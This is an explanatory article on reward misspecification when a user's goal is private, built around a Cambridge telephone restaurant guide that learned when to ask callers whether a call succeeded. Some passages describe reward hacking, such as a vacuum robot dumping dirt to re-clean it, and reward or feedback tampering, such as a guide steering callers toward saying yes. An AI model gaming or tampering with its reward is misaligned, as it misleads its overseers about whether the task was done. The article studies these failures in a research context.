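# Reward misspecification when only the user knows the goal

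## Why the reward cannot be computed when the goal is private

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the number a machine-learning system learns to maximise and the outcome people want from it. Many of the best-known cases are design errors, in which someone wrote down a score that the system learned to earn without doing the job. The mismatch can also arise without such an error. If success means giving one person what they want, and only that person knows what that is, the designer can define success correctly but have no way to check whether the system has achieved it.

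Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. In each situation, or state, the system picks an action, the state changes, and the system receives a number, the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. The system picks its actions using a rule called its policy, which training adjusts to increase the expected return. Nobody shows the system the correct action. It learns what to aim for only from the reward, so an error in the reward makes it aim for the wrong thing.

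Take a telephone service that recommends restaurants. A caller names a part of town, a price range or a type of food, the guide suggests somewhere, and the caller may then ask for the address, postcode or phone number. The state is the conversation so far, as far as the guide's speech recogniser made it out. The actions are the things the guide can say next, such as asking about price or offering a restaurant. Su, Gašić and Young (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, trained a guide of this sort for Cambridge, and their scoring rule fits on one line:

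return = 20 × success − number of turns

Success is 1 if the caller got everything the caller wanted and 0 otherwise. A turn is one exchange between guide and caller. The guide loses 1 at every turn, which pushes it to be brief, and gains 20 at the end of a successful call. (Many systems also shrink rewards that come later. Calls like these usually last six or seven turns, so Su and colleagues note that the shrinking factor is normally 0.99 or 1, which hardly matters.)

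After each call, the learning algorithm uses the rewards to revise its estimate of the total reward that a given reply in a given state tends to bring by the end of the call. The guide then favours replies with higher estimates. This procedure depends on somebody or something supplying the value of "success".

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a person and a robot who both receive the person's reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person observes. Simplified to the system's own actions, the reward is R(s, a; θ), where s is the state, a the action and θ the hidden goal. For the restaurant guide, θ might be "somewhere cheap in the centre, with its address". R is then −1 at every turn, plus 20 on the last turn if the conversation has supplied everything in θ. The designer knows all of this except θ, and the guide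 can hold only a belief about θ, meaning a probability distribution over the goals a caller might have.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the economist's problem of an employer and an employee. An employee has their own desires, so the employer's incentives have to work against them. They argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the gap in information, because a designer who could write down the correct reward could program it in. That holds in their model, where they assume the robot has no other aims. It may not hold for every trained system, but it describes the restaurant guide well.

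### Two callers, one transcript

Suppose two people ring the guide and have the same conversation, word for word. Each hears of a restaurant, asks for the address, says thank you and hangs up after six turns. The first caller wanted only a restaurant and its address. The second also needed the phone number but forgot to ask for it, and notices only afterwards. The first call gets a reward of 20 − 6 = 14, while the second gets −6.

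The two calls have identical transcripts, so any reward computed from the transcript is the same for both. A larger model or a more careful human reader would not help, because the text doesn't show how the callers differ. If 70% of people who have this conversation go away satisfied, the best estimate of the return is 0.7 × 14 + 0.3 × (−6) = 8, which is 6 too low for the first caller and 14 too high for the second. More data would make the 70% more precise, but it would not bring the estimate closer to either caller's actual return.

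Real calls are never quite identical, and a recording might capture a hesitation that a transcript leaves out. A richer record shrinks the set of goals that fit it, though usually not to one. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) defines the general version of this set as all tasks that match in everything the system can observe and differ only in rewards it never sees.

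Training maximises the expected return, so the average of 8 is still useful for comparing one way of handling calls with another. If the guide spent a seventh turn offering the phone number, both callers would leave satisfied, for a return of 13 each. Since 13 is higher than 8, the guide should learn to make the offer. But someone first has to establish the 70% by finding out what a sample of callers really wanted. Without that, a designer will probably use a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true reward. An obvious proxy counts a call as a success if the guide answered every question the caller asked.

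| | Satisfied caller (70%) | Caller who needed the number (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six turns, true return | 14 | −6 | 8 |
| Six turns, proxy | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Seven turns with the number offered, true return | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Seven turns with the number offered, proxy | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The seventh turn carries a penalty of 1 under the proxy and brings no gain, so training would teach the guide to leave the number out.

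A reward with a smaller average error can still lead to a worse policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the reward gap as proxy minus true reward, and scores a policy's misalignment by the average absolute size of that gap. On the six-turn call, the proxy is exactly right for 70% of callers and 20 too high for the rest, an average gap of 6. The estimate of 8 is 6 too low for the first group and 14 too high for the second, an average gap of 8.4. By this measure the proxy is better, even though using it leads to the worse policy. This can happen in practice, because one success predictor that Su and colleagues built awards the full 20 whenever the predicted chance of success is above one half. A call rated at 70% would therefore score 14 for both kinds of caller.

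### A wrong formula and an unmeasurable reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives reasons to separate the phone-number case from bad reward design. It sorts accidents by where the process went wrong. In some, the designer wrote down the wrong objective, so maximising it does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. In others, the designer knows the correct objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, such as consulting a person, but cannot practically do so often, and the system extrapolates badly from the few evaluations it gets.

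Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a standard textbook example of the wrong formula, a vacuum robot that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again repeatedly. The restaurant equivalent would be a rule that gave a reward of 20 for naming any restaurant. Researchers call the resulting behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it into cases where the scoring rule is flawed and cases where the rule is reasonable but bugs in the environment let the agent bypass the task. Designers fix the first kind by changing what they reward and the second by changing the environment, and they can do either without consulting a user.

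A list of every user's true goal would not help the vacuum robot's designer, because the robot's formula rewards the wrong thing whatever the owner wants. For the restaurant guide, the same list would solve the problem. Its designer already had the right formula, "the user's goal was met", and lacked only the goals needed to compute it. The guide's reward was misspecified only because a proxy replaced that formula.

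"Concrete Problems in AI Safety," by Amodei and colleagues, uses a cleaning robot as a running example. The robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but set stray cellphones aside, because a phone probably belongs to somebody. It could ask people whether they have lost anything, though perhaps not very often. The rule is clear enough, but applying it takes a fact that only someone else knows, which is whether the object is theirs.

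*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's unstated intent as the true reward and the typed prompt as a lossy proxy for it. It therefore counts an agent that satisfies the prompt to the letter but violates the intent as reward hacking, a failure with the same structure as one during training. The paper also cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy is safe from hacking only if it or the true reward is constant, so no useful proxy is safe. The parallel with training is sound once a system is optimising a proxy hard, but it fits the second caller less well. The guide in that six-turn call exploited nothing and answered every question, yet the caller still didn't get the number. Calling this hacking also suggests the wrong fix, because a tighter scoring rule would still have only the transcript to work from.

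### Late rewards and tampered ones

Late or infrequent rewards are a familiar difficulty in reinforcement learning. The guide receives its reward of 20 only at the end of a call, and the algorithm has to work out which of six replies led to it. Chess has the same difficulty, since a win may take forty moves, but anyone can see the win on the board when it comes.

The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds small rewards along the way. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates the classic result by Ng and colleagues. If the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is γφ(s′) − φ(s), where γ is the discount factor and φ is any score for how promising a state looks, then the best policy stays the same and the system finds it sooner. For the guide, φ might count the requests it has answered so far. Over a whole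 call, the extra rewards cancel except for a constant that depends on the starting state, so both callers' returns shift by the same amount and remain tied.

*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) distinguishes sparse rewards from unobservable ones. In a sparse-reward task, the system always observes its reward, even if the reward is nearly always zero. When some rewards are unobservable, plentiful rewards elsewhere in the task may not make up for them. Kazemipour and colleagues give the example of a human supervisor who hands out the rewards and then leaves the room. The task has not changed, and the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present, but the system no longer receives them. A system that can never observe some of the rewards is not guaranteed to learn the best policy. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) uses the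 label "hopeless" for the extreme case, in which the system never observes any reward and every policy is the best one for some reward function consistent with what it has seen. A restaurant guide is better off, because it can count turns and its designer knows roughly what callers tend to want.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. A guide that overwrote the success flag in its own memory would be tampering. The second caller's −6 goes unrecorded even though the guide hasn't tampered with anything.

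The two problems meet once a system asks people for their verdict, because their answers then help determine the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term "feedback tampering" for cases where an agent influences how its reward function is trained or updated. A guide that learned to ask "You've got everything you need, haven't you?" would be partway to feedback tampering.

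### What each way out asks of the user

Su and colleagues write in their abstract that the reward is hard to measure because the goal "is frequently known only to the user". They add that the system can ask users whether it met the goal, but asking can be intrusive, and the accuracy of the answers varies a great deal.

Work on reinforcement learning often assumes that reward is observable, which Regan and Boutilier (2012) call a "convenient fiction" in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. They point out that how the world responds to actions is often fairly stable within an application, while rewards reflect the goals of particular users and have to be learned from each user. In *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog Systems*, Zhang, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) note that a video game or Go can serve as its own training environment, whereas training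 a dialogue policy requires real people, which is costly.

Laboratories avoid the problem by assigning the goal. They pay someone to phone in and follow a task sheet, or they write a user simulator, a program that plays the caller with a randomly drawn goal. In both cases they know θ and can compute the reward. This method is still in use. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from a detailed image caption, deletes some of the details, and rewards an assistant for recovering them by questioning a simulated user with limited patience.

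Paid callers are an unreliable substitute because they don't always follow their sheets. Su's (2018) doctoral thesis on the same line of work, *Reinforcement Learning and Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation*, gives the example of a caller whose sheet called for a phone number. The caller never asked for it and rated the conversation a success, but by the sheet's criteria it was a failure. Su reports that paid callers depart from their sheets at least 20% of the time. Members of the public have no sheet, so a deployed system needs another way to determine the reward.

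A dialogue system can predict from the transcript whether a call succeeded, using a reward model trained on earlier calls. This requires no feedback from the current caller, but someone must have labelled the earlier calls or built a simulator to generate them. Also, no predictor can distinguish two callers who had different goals but produced identical transcripts.

The system can infer the goal from what the user does, which avoids interrupting the user but works best when the user acts partly for the system's benefit. An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out thinking every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Someone who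 follows that preference makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that takes the choice at face value concludes that θ is somewhere above one half and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person had made one of each, worth 1, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. So the person does better by giving up 0.04 to send a clearer signal. Inference also goes wrong when the user model (the system's assumption about how a person with a given goal would behave) is wrong, and the caller who forgot the phone number gives the system no evidence from which to infer the goal.

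Asking before acting, the seventh turn in the table, can improve the current decision, while a verdict collected afterwards comes too late to do so. A question is worth asking when the expected gain from hearing the answer first, which decision theorists call the value of information, outweighs the burden of asking. The user also has to know the answer and be able to express it in a usable form. Regan and Boutilier warn that people find it extremely hard to express the strength of their preferences as numbers, and that they can confuse how good a situation is in itself with how good its consequences are. Their procedure uses only yes-or-no questions about whether a reward is at least a given amount, which can be rephrased as a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble.

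The system also has to pick the right question. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) studied tool-using agents trained with ideal simulated users. When the test hid an identifier that the user had stated, the agent already asked for it in 76% of cases, and 94% of those gaps closed. Yet hidden identifiers accounted for only about one point of a 12.7-point loss in performance. The agent did not know which requirement was still open. The second caller's case also differs from the hidden-identifier test, because the caller never mentioned the phone number.

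Asking users afterwards whether the call succeeded takes only a yes or a no, but by then they have the least reason to stay on the line. Su and colleagues report that callers often hang up as soon as they have their information. Some who do answer say yes out of politeness, and paid callers worry that a no will affect their pay. Suppose 70% of callers are satisfied and all of them say yes, as do half of the other 30%. A yes then raises the chance of success from 70% to about 82%, and the estimated return from 8 to about 10.5, still well short of 14. A no would show that the call had failed, but only 15% of callers would give one.

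Finally, the system can ask the user to approve each action. This gives the user the most control but takes the most attention. If each approval took the restaurant guide an extra turn, the six-turn call would take twelve turns, and the satisfied caller's return would fall from 14 to 8. Approvals would not help the other caller, whose return would fall from −6 to −12, because each one covers only the reply just proposed, and a person can approve six sensible replies in a row without remembering the phone number.

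## A telephone restaurant guide that learned when to ask its callers

The restaurant guide in these examples is a real system that a research group at the University of Cambridge trained over the telephone. The group had its scoring rule but could not tell whether an ordinary caller's call had succeeded. Between 2015 and 2018 it published two remedies. One was a predictor that judged each call from its record, without asking the caller anything. The other was a predictor that learned from callers' own answers, which the guide requested only when the prediction was uncertain.

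The guide covers about 150 venues. A speech recogniser turns the caller's words into text, a decoder reduces the text to a short code such as "request(phone)", and a tracker updates the guide's estimate of what the caller wants. The policy chooses among 20 kinds of action, such as asking for a price range or confirming an area, and a template turns the choice into a sentence.

*Learning from Real Users* (2015), by Su, Vandyke and colleagues, explains that the group wanted to train the guide on the public but had no service that would attract callers. So the group hired callers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each caller received a task, phoned the guide, and then reported whether the call had succeeded.

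### Two verdicts on one call

Because the researchers had set the tasks, they could judge each call in two ways. A call was an objective success if the guide had supplied everything on the caller's task sheet. It was a subjective success if the caller answered yes to the question "Did you find all the information you were looking for?"

The verdicts often differed. If a caller forgot to ask for the phone number on the sheet but still answered yes, the call was an objective failure and a subjective success. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, attribute the disagreement to forgotten requirements and careless answers. Neither verdict is a safe reward. The objective one penalises the guide for the caller's lapse, even though the guide answered every question it received. The subjective one gives the full 20 points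 to a call that left out part of the task.

The group had previously trained only on calls where the two verdicts agreed. In the experiment that Su and colleagues describe in 2018, the guide needed about 850 calls to get 500 usable ones, so 41% were discarded. In the 2016 experiment it needed about 700, and 29% were discarded. This filter also biased the sample, because many of the discarded calls were successes according to the caller but failures according to the sheet. From those calls, a guide might have learned to offer something the caller had forgotten.

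The filter didn't produce a better guide. Between the 400th and 500th usable call, 85.0% of callers to the filtered system reported success, the lowest of four systems in the 2016 paper. The method also needs task sheets, which members of the public don't have, so their own judgment of the call is the only one available.

### A predictor trained on simulated callers

The first remedy starts with a user simulator. The simulator's goal is recorded, so every simulated call can be scored correctly against it. The group trained a neural network to predict that score from the call alone, then used the network's predictions as the reward during calls with real people.

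The network is recurrent, so it processes the call turn by turn and carries a summary forward. At each turn it receives the most likely interpretation of what the caller just did, the guide's belief, the guide's action, and the turn number as a fraction of the 30-turn limit. In the full version this input is 617 numbers per turn, 575 of them for the belief. A compact version uses 74, replacing the probabilities for each attribute with a single measure of how spread out they are, so the same network could in principle serve a hotel guide or a bus timetable. After the last turn the network outputs a probability of success. If it is above one half, the guide gets its 20 points.

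The group trained one set of networks on 18,000 simulated calls and another on 1,000. The simulator garbled 15% of the caller's meaning in both sets to imitate a poor line. One test used 1,000 fresh calls with the same amount of garbling, and a harder one used 3,000 calls at each of four levels from 0% to 45%. With the larger training set, every version scored above 0.93 on the F-measure, which combines how many of a predictor's positive predictions are right with how many of the actual positives it finds (1 is perfect). *Learning from Real Users* calls the same 93% figure plain accuracy. With 1,000 training calls, the scores fell somewhat, and the simple success-or-failure network held up best.

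Some versions predicted the whole return instead of a yes or no. The 2015 paper gives their typical error as about 3 points on the easier test and 5 on the harder one, while the 2018 paper gives 0.03 and 0.05. The larger figures are easier to believe, because a related set of networks in Su's thesis missed the return by 5 to 7 points, when the average return was only 8 to 10.

For the trial with paid callers, the group chose the success-or-failure network. It trained three policies with the network's reward and three with the agreement filter, each on 500 usable calls, then switched learning off and collected 600 more calls. Among callers who reached a network-trained guide, 89.5% reported success, compared with 84.9% for the filter-trained guides. On a quality scale from 0 to 5, the scores were 3.94 and 3.77. The standard error on each percentage was about 2 points, so the 4.6-point gap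 could be due to chance. The group concluded only that the network's reward, which also made use of every call, works at least as well as the filter's.

This result is useful because the network had no access to the callers' tasks. But simulated callers ask for everything in their goal, so in simulation, meeting the goal is nearly the same as answering every request. *Learning from Real Users* acknowledges this and treats it as an advantage, because the guide isn't penalized when a real caller forgets to ask for something. That is an advantage if the aim is to train a guide that responds well to requests. It also means the network computes roughly the proxy reward from the phone-number example, with the same effect on what the guide learns to offer.

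Simulated callers are also too patient. When Su and colleagues plotted the calls, the simulated successes were mostly short, and most of the simulated failures had run to the 30-turn limit. Real callers hang up when they lose patience, so their failed calls varied in length. A network that had mainly learned that long calls fail would do very well on simulated tests but miss a short failed call from an irritated real person. The trial with paid callers suggests that this problem wasn't severe, at least on this task. But someone still has to build the simulator, and real callers may differ from it in unforeseen ways.

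### Asking only about doubtful calls

The second remedy learns from callers' answers instead of simulated verdicts, and it limits how many callers have to answer.

The predictor here is a Gaussian process classifier, which estimates whether a call succeeded by comparing it with earlier calls whose outcome a caller has reported. To be comparable, calls of different lengths have to take the same form. A separate network therefore compresses each call into 64 numbers. The group trained it to rebuild the turn-by-turn record from those 64 numbers, using 8,565 recordings from earlier trials, and it needed no success labels for this. (The papers describe the method as learning from scratch. That is true of the policy and the classifier, but the compression step did rely on thousands of old calls.)

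The classifier measures how closely two compressed calls d and d′ are related by

k(d, d′) = p² exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + σₙ²

The first part is large when the calls are close together and shrinks as they move apart, at a rate that l controls. The size of p sets how much the estimates can vary overall. The last part, σₙ², is a noise term that allows for wrong answers. Suppose two nearly identical calls end with one caller saying yes and the other no. Without the noise term, a classifier would have to change its estimate sharply between them to fit both answers. With the term, the estimate for such calls can fall somewhere in the middle, and the guide will ask again on the next one.

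For a new call, the classifier produces a score μ, positive if success is likely, and a variance σ² that says how uncertain the score is. It turns these into a probability:

P(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts 0 to one half and large positive numbers to nearly 1. The variance is in the denominator, so greater uncertainty moves the probability toward one half.

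The guide asks the caller whether the call succeeded if P(success) lies between 1 − λ and λ. The answer then decides whether the guide gets the 20 points, and the guide adds the call to its labelled examples. Otherwise it doesn't ask, and counts the call as a success if P(success) is above λ or as a failure if it is below 1 − λ. λ starts at 1, so the guide asks every caller at first. Over the first 50 calls λ falls to 0.85, and after that the guide asks only when P(success) is between 0.15 and 0.85.

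Su and colleagues print two calls that illustrate the difference, but they don't give the classifier's numbers for either, so the ones here are invented. In the first call, the caller wants European food, hears of the Hotel du Vin, asks for its address and phone number, gets both and says goodbye, all in three turns. Many earlier calls went the same way, so the variance is small. With μ = 1.5 and σ² = 0.25, P(success) = Φ(1.5 / 1.118) = Φ(1.34), or about 0.91. Because this is above 0.85, the guide lets the caller go without asking and records a return of 20 − 3 = 17.

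The second call is on a bad line. The caller wants somewhere expensive in the south of town, turns down the first suggestion, accepts another, and asks for more details. At one point the recogniser's best guess at the caller's words is "What is the pub called for free you any?", and only its fifth guess contains "post code". The call takes six turns. Suppose the score is again 1.5, but the classifier has seen few similar calls, so σ² = 3. Then P(success) = Φ(1.5 / 2) = Φ(0.75), or about 0.77, and the guide asks. A yes gives a return of 14 and a no gives −6. Either way, when the next garbled call of this kind comes in, the classifier will have a similar call with a known answer, so the variance will be lower and the guide may not need to ask.

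Su chose λ = 0.85 after trying 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 on simulated callers. All four values greatly reduced the number of questions, and 0.85 gave the best policy with slightly more questions than the others. The rule has no term for the burden of asking a question, so λ has to stand in for one. At 0.85, the guide asks the caller only when it has more than a 15% chance of being wrong by 20 points, which is an expected error of 3 points. A service whose callers hated being asked would need a lower λ, but the method gives no way to work out how much lower.

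The caller's answer comes too late to improve the call it is about, so it helps only people who phone later, and the caller gets nothing for the effort of answering.

### Fewer questions, and the failures that slipped through

The 2016 and 2018 papers compare guides that differ only in how they obtain the value of "success". The figures are the percentage of callers who reported success during training, with one standard error.

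| Source of the success verdict | Calls 400 to 500 | Calls 500 to 850 |
|---|---|---|
| Only calls where sheet and caller agree | 85.0 ± 2.1 | not run |
| Network trained on 1,000 simulated calls | 89.0 ± 1.8 | not run |
| Every caller's answer, taken as given | 90.7 ± 1.7 | 87.1 ± 1.0 |
| Classifier, with questions on doubtful calls | 91.7 ± 1.6 | 90.9 ± 0.9 |

Up to 500 calls, the last three are too close to separate. After that, the guide that asked selectively stayed at about 91%, while the one that trusted every caller's answer fell to 87.1%, a statistically significant difference. Over three training runs of 850 calls each, the selective guide asked its question 454 times, or about 150 times per run, while the other guide used 850 answers per run.

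Su and colleagues attribute the benefit to the noise term. When the guide takes every answer at face value, a careless answer adds an error to the reward, whereas the classifier can correct for it using answers from similar calls. This explanation is reasonable, but they only presume it, and they didn't test the selective guide without the noise term. Part of the benefit could come from smoothing over many calls.

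In a simulation, Su had callers give the wrong verdict 35% of the time and compared the selective guide with one whose classifier got an answer after every other call. The selective guide reached a success rate of about 93%, and the other levelled off lower. So when answers are very unreliable, fewer well-chosen ones can work better than a larger number. The simulated mistakes were random, however, while real callers tend to err in one direction, often answering yes when the call failed by the task sheet. The noise term treats a wrong yes and a wrong no alike, and it can only detect an error that conflicts with the answers from similar calls. If everyone who forgets the phone number answers yes, there is no conflict, and the classifier will become very confident that such calls succeed.

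The classifier had a mixed record on the 2,096 calls it decided alone. By the callers' verdicts, 1,892 of these succeeded and 204 failed. The classifier recognised practically all the successes but only 52% of the failures, so the guide still earned 20 points for each of the other 98 or so failed calls. Overall, the classifier was right about 95% of the time, but predicting success every time would have been right for 90% of the calls.

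The rule allowed the guide to be wrong on up to 15% of the calls it accepted without asking, and it was wrong on about 5%. Averaged over all 2,096 calls, the missed failures inflate the reward by less than one point. They matter more for training if they have a common cause. If one of the guide's habits tends to produce failures that look like successes, each such failure adds 20 points of reward for that habit. Because the guide doesn't ask about calls it is confident of, callers have no chance to correct the mistake. Occasionally asking after a confident prediction would give some protection, but Su and colleagues' rule doesn't provide for this after the first 50 calls.

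The researchers knew that 204 of the calls had failed, even though the learning algorithm hadn't requested feedback on them, because the trial questioned every paid caller after every call. The algorithm ignored most of the answers. This was a sensible way to check its predictions, but it means that the figure of 454 counts only the answers the algorithm used. Since every caller was questioned each time, the trial can't show whether people find a rare question less annoying than a constant one, or whether callers who answer differ from those who would have hung up. Mechanical Turk workers had a reason to finish the survey, but members of the public would leave some questions unanswered, probably not at random, and the method doesn't account for missing answers.

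The comparison also has an awkward inconsistency, because Su and colleagues argue that callers' verdicts are unreliable and then use them to rank the guides. Careless answers do little harm here, since they should affect both guides about equally and mostly average out over the 1,050 calls behind each of the later figures. A shared tendency to say yes is a bigger problem, because a guide that leaves callers content but underinformed will beat one that is thorough but slightly tedious. The researchers computed the objective verdict for these calls, but their comparison reports only the subjective one. The 2015 paper reasonably defends a similar choice on the ground that objective scores mislead when callers stray from their sheets. Reporting both results would still have shown whether the 3.8-point advantage held up on the stricter measure.

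The standard errors also deserve some caution, because they match what one gets by treating all 1,050 calls as independent. Each method produced only three separately trained policies, and policies trained the same way can turn out quite differently, so three is a small number to support a difference of 3.8 points. The drop in the number of questions is much too large to come from that variation, so it is the more secure finding.

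### Older formulas for satisfaction

Researchers had been trying to predict what callers think of a call since the 1990s. The best-known attempt is PARADISE, which Marilyn Walker and colleagues published in 1997. It models satisfaction as a weighted sum:

satisfaction ≈ α × task success − w₁ × cost₁ − w₂ × cost₂ − …

The costs are counts, such as the number of turns or how often the system asked for confirmation. To find the weights, researchers collect calls with satisfaction ratings, put all the quantities on a common scale so that they can compare different systems, and fit a linear regression. According to Zhang and colleagues, most evaluations of task-oriented dialogue systems still followed this framework in 2020.

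The Cambridge reward looks like a simplified version of the PARADISE formula, with only one cost and with weights of 20 and 1 that the designers chose by hand. Fitted weights would be better if callers' patience differs from what the designers assumed, and other researchers have used PARADISE as a training reward for this reason. But the formula takes task success as an input, and with a real caller, task success is unknown. The formula can help set how much each turn should count against a success, but it can't determine whether the call succeeded.

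In Stefan Ultes's approach, called interaction quality, experts review recorded conversations and rate how satisfied the user would be, and a predictor learns to imitate their ratings. Ultes and Wolfgang Minker reported in 2015 that such ratings correlate strongly with task success. Experts are more consistent than hurried callers, and their pay does not depend on the answer. Su and colleagues object that accurate expert ratings are hard to get. Experts and predictors also cannot tell apart two callers whose transcripts are identical.

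### Language models as judges of satisfaction

Newer work often leaves the judging to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which is trained on huge amounts of text. Such a model needs no hand-built list of features and can take in the full wording of a conversation. The results from 2026 are not encouraging about whether this makes the old prediction problem much easier.

In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell from a user's next message that the previous reply had been unsatisfying. They used ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the unsatisfying replies. Of 824 messages, 17.8% followed such a reply. The models were scored on average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that really did follow an unsatisfying reply, averaged over progressively looser thresholds for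 flagging. Random guessing would score 17.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored about 26%, and a far smaller model the researchers trained on the task scored 33%.

GPT-5.1's score fell to about 20%, close to guessing, when it also received the reply that the user was reacting to. One reason seems to be that it mistook a change of subject for a sign of annoyance, when people often change the subject because they are finished with the last one. Dissatisfied messages could also be very short. One user, given a draft of an Instagram profile for a watch shop, replied only "SHORTER". Some methods did better on messages like this when they compared them with the same user's previous message, because the change in manner carried information that the word alone did not. Each test had perhaps 45 dissatisfied messages, so the exact ranking of methods is uncertain. A telephone guide would have even more trouble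 detecting dissatisfaction, because a caller who hangs up leaves no next message to analyse.

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether more knowledge of the user helps, using tools that write personalised research reports. Four language-model judges had to predict which outputs real users had liked. They had the same context as the users, including the users' papers and highlights, along with six worked examples. None of them did better than always giving the more common answer. The judges were off-the-shelf models, and the paper acknowledges that extensive engineering might improve the results.

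*Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to build differences between people into the predictor. A language model first infers what the user seems to want and whether the reply meets that need, then predicts the feedback score. The method also sorts users into two groups and trains a separate predictor for each, so that a minority's different tastes aren't averaged away. This is one of the few ways the same conversation could get different scores for different people. But it requires information about the person beforehand, and a telephone restaurant guide doesn't have that information about a stranger who calls.

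Some studies measure satisfaction without asking users. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) had a DeepSeek model score programmers' satisfaction in each conversation from 1 to 5. The researchers then reviewed the scores by hand, counting thanks as a good sign and complaints about errors as a bad one. This is a workable way to describe a large archive, but it would be risky as a reward because a programmer who quietly gives up and writes the code alone leaves neither thanks nor complaints.

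All of these studies try to predict satisfaction. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) asked whether satisfaction is worth predicting if the aim is to find out whether a task got done. They studied customer-service agents for shops and airlines in a test environment where one program plays the customer and another checks the outcome, such as whether the booking in the database changed. Three people who didn't know the outcomes rated 150 of the conversations. Of the conversations the panel rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so the rating carried practically no information about success.

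Two language-model judges closely matched the panel's satisfaction ratings, with correlations of about 0.83 and 0.85. They are good judges by the usual standard, agreement with people, but the ratings they reproduced didn't track the outcome. In one case, the researchers cut an agent off in the middle of its task. All its conversations failed, yet people rated them higher than those of any other deliberately weakened version.

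The panel members were outsiders reading transcripts of conversations with simulated customers. A real traveller whose flight change never went through would eventually find out and be much less satisfied than the panel was. The finding is therefore about how a conversation looks. It applies to expert raters and to any judge that works from the text, but less directly to the Cambridge callers, who at least knew what was on their sheets.

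Bodhwani and colleagues also found a judge that did better. It was given the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls (the commands sent to the booking or order system), and was instructed to put task resolution and company policy first. Of the conversations it approved, 20.0% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. Another judge had none of that information and was asked only how the conversation felt. Of the conversations it approved, 32.7% had failed. The researchers attribute the difference to the evidence each judge had, not the strength of the model.

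Even the better judge chose the worse of two almost equally able agents 31% of the time, although it ranked 25 agents of widely varying ability nearly correctly. This is a concern for training because a policy usually improves in small steps, so the reward has to distinguish versions that differ only slightly.

A restaurant guide could supply some of the information this judge needed. It logs its database searches, so a judge could check whether the restaurant it named was cheap and in the centre. Bodhwani and colleagues' judge also had the customer's goal, which they could provide because the test environment had assigned it.

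## Formal models of an agent that pays to learn its reward

The Cambridge guide asked whenever its predictor was unsure, and the price of a question appeared nowhere in its rule. Researchers have built formal models of how an agent should ration its questions. In the oldest of the three covered here, the agent can ask about any reward before it acts. In active reinforcement learning, it can pay to see the reward it is earning at that moment. In a monitored Markov decision process, a separate process controls whether it sees a reward at all. (A Markov decision process is the standard setting of states, actions and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.)

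### Questions that shrink the set of possible rewards

Regan and Boutilier start with an agent that knows how the world responds to its actions but has only an upper and a lower bound on each reward. The set 𝓡 contains every reward function within those bounds. The agent has to pick a policy without knowing which member of 𝓡 is the user's.

They describe a policy by its visitation frequencies f(s, a), a discounted count of how often it takes action a in state s. The policy's value under a reward function r is then r · f, each reward multiplied by its frequency and added up. Three definitions follow, in which g stands for any policy the agent could have chosen instead:

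regret of f under r = max over g of (r · g − r · f)

maximum regret of f = the largest regret of f under any r in 𝓡

minimax regret = the smallest maximum regret that any policy f can achieve

Under minimax regret, the agent picks a policy and an adversary then picks the reward function, within known bounds, under which that policy falls furthest short of the best one. The agent chooses the policy that makes this largest shortfall as small as possible. If the minimax regret is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ, whichever reward function within the bounds matches what the user wants. The agent needs to know these bounds but doesn't need probabilities over reward functions.

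Suppose a call to the restaurant guide can end in one of two states, with the caller at a Thai restaurant or at an Italian one. The guide knows that the Thai place is worth between 4 and 6 to the caller, and the Italian place between 0 and 8. If it recommends the Thai place, it could lose at most 8 − 4 = 4. If it recommends the Italian place, it could lose 6 − 0 = 6. So it should recommend the Thai place. (Regan and Boutilier also allow policies that choose at random. Recommending the Thai place 60% of the time would bring the worst expected loss down to 2.4.)

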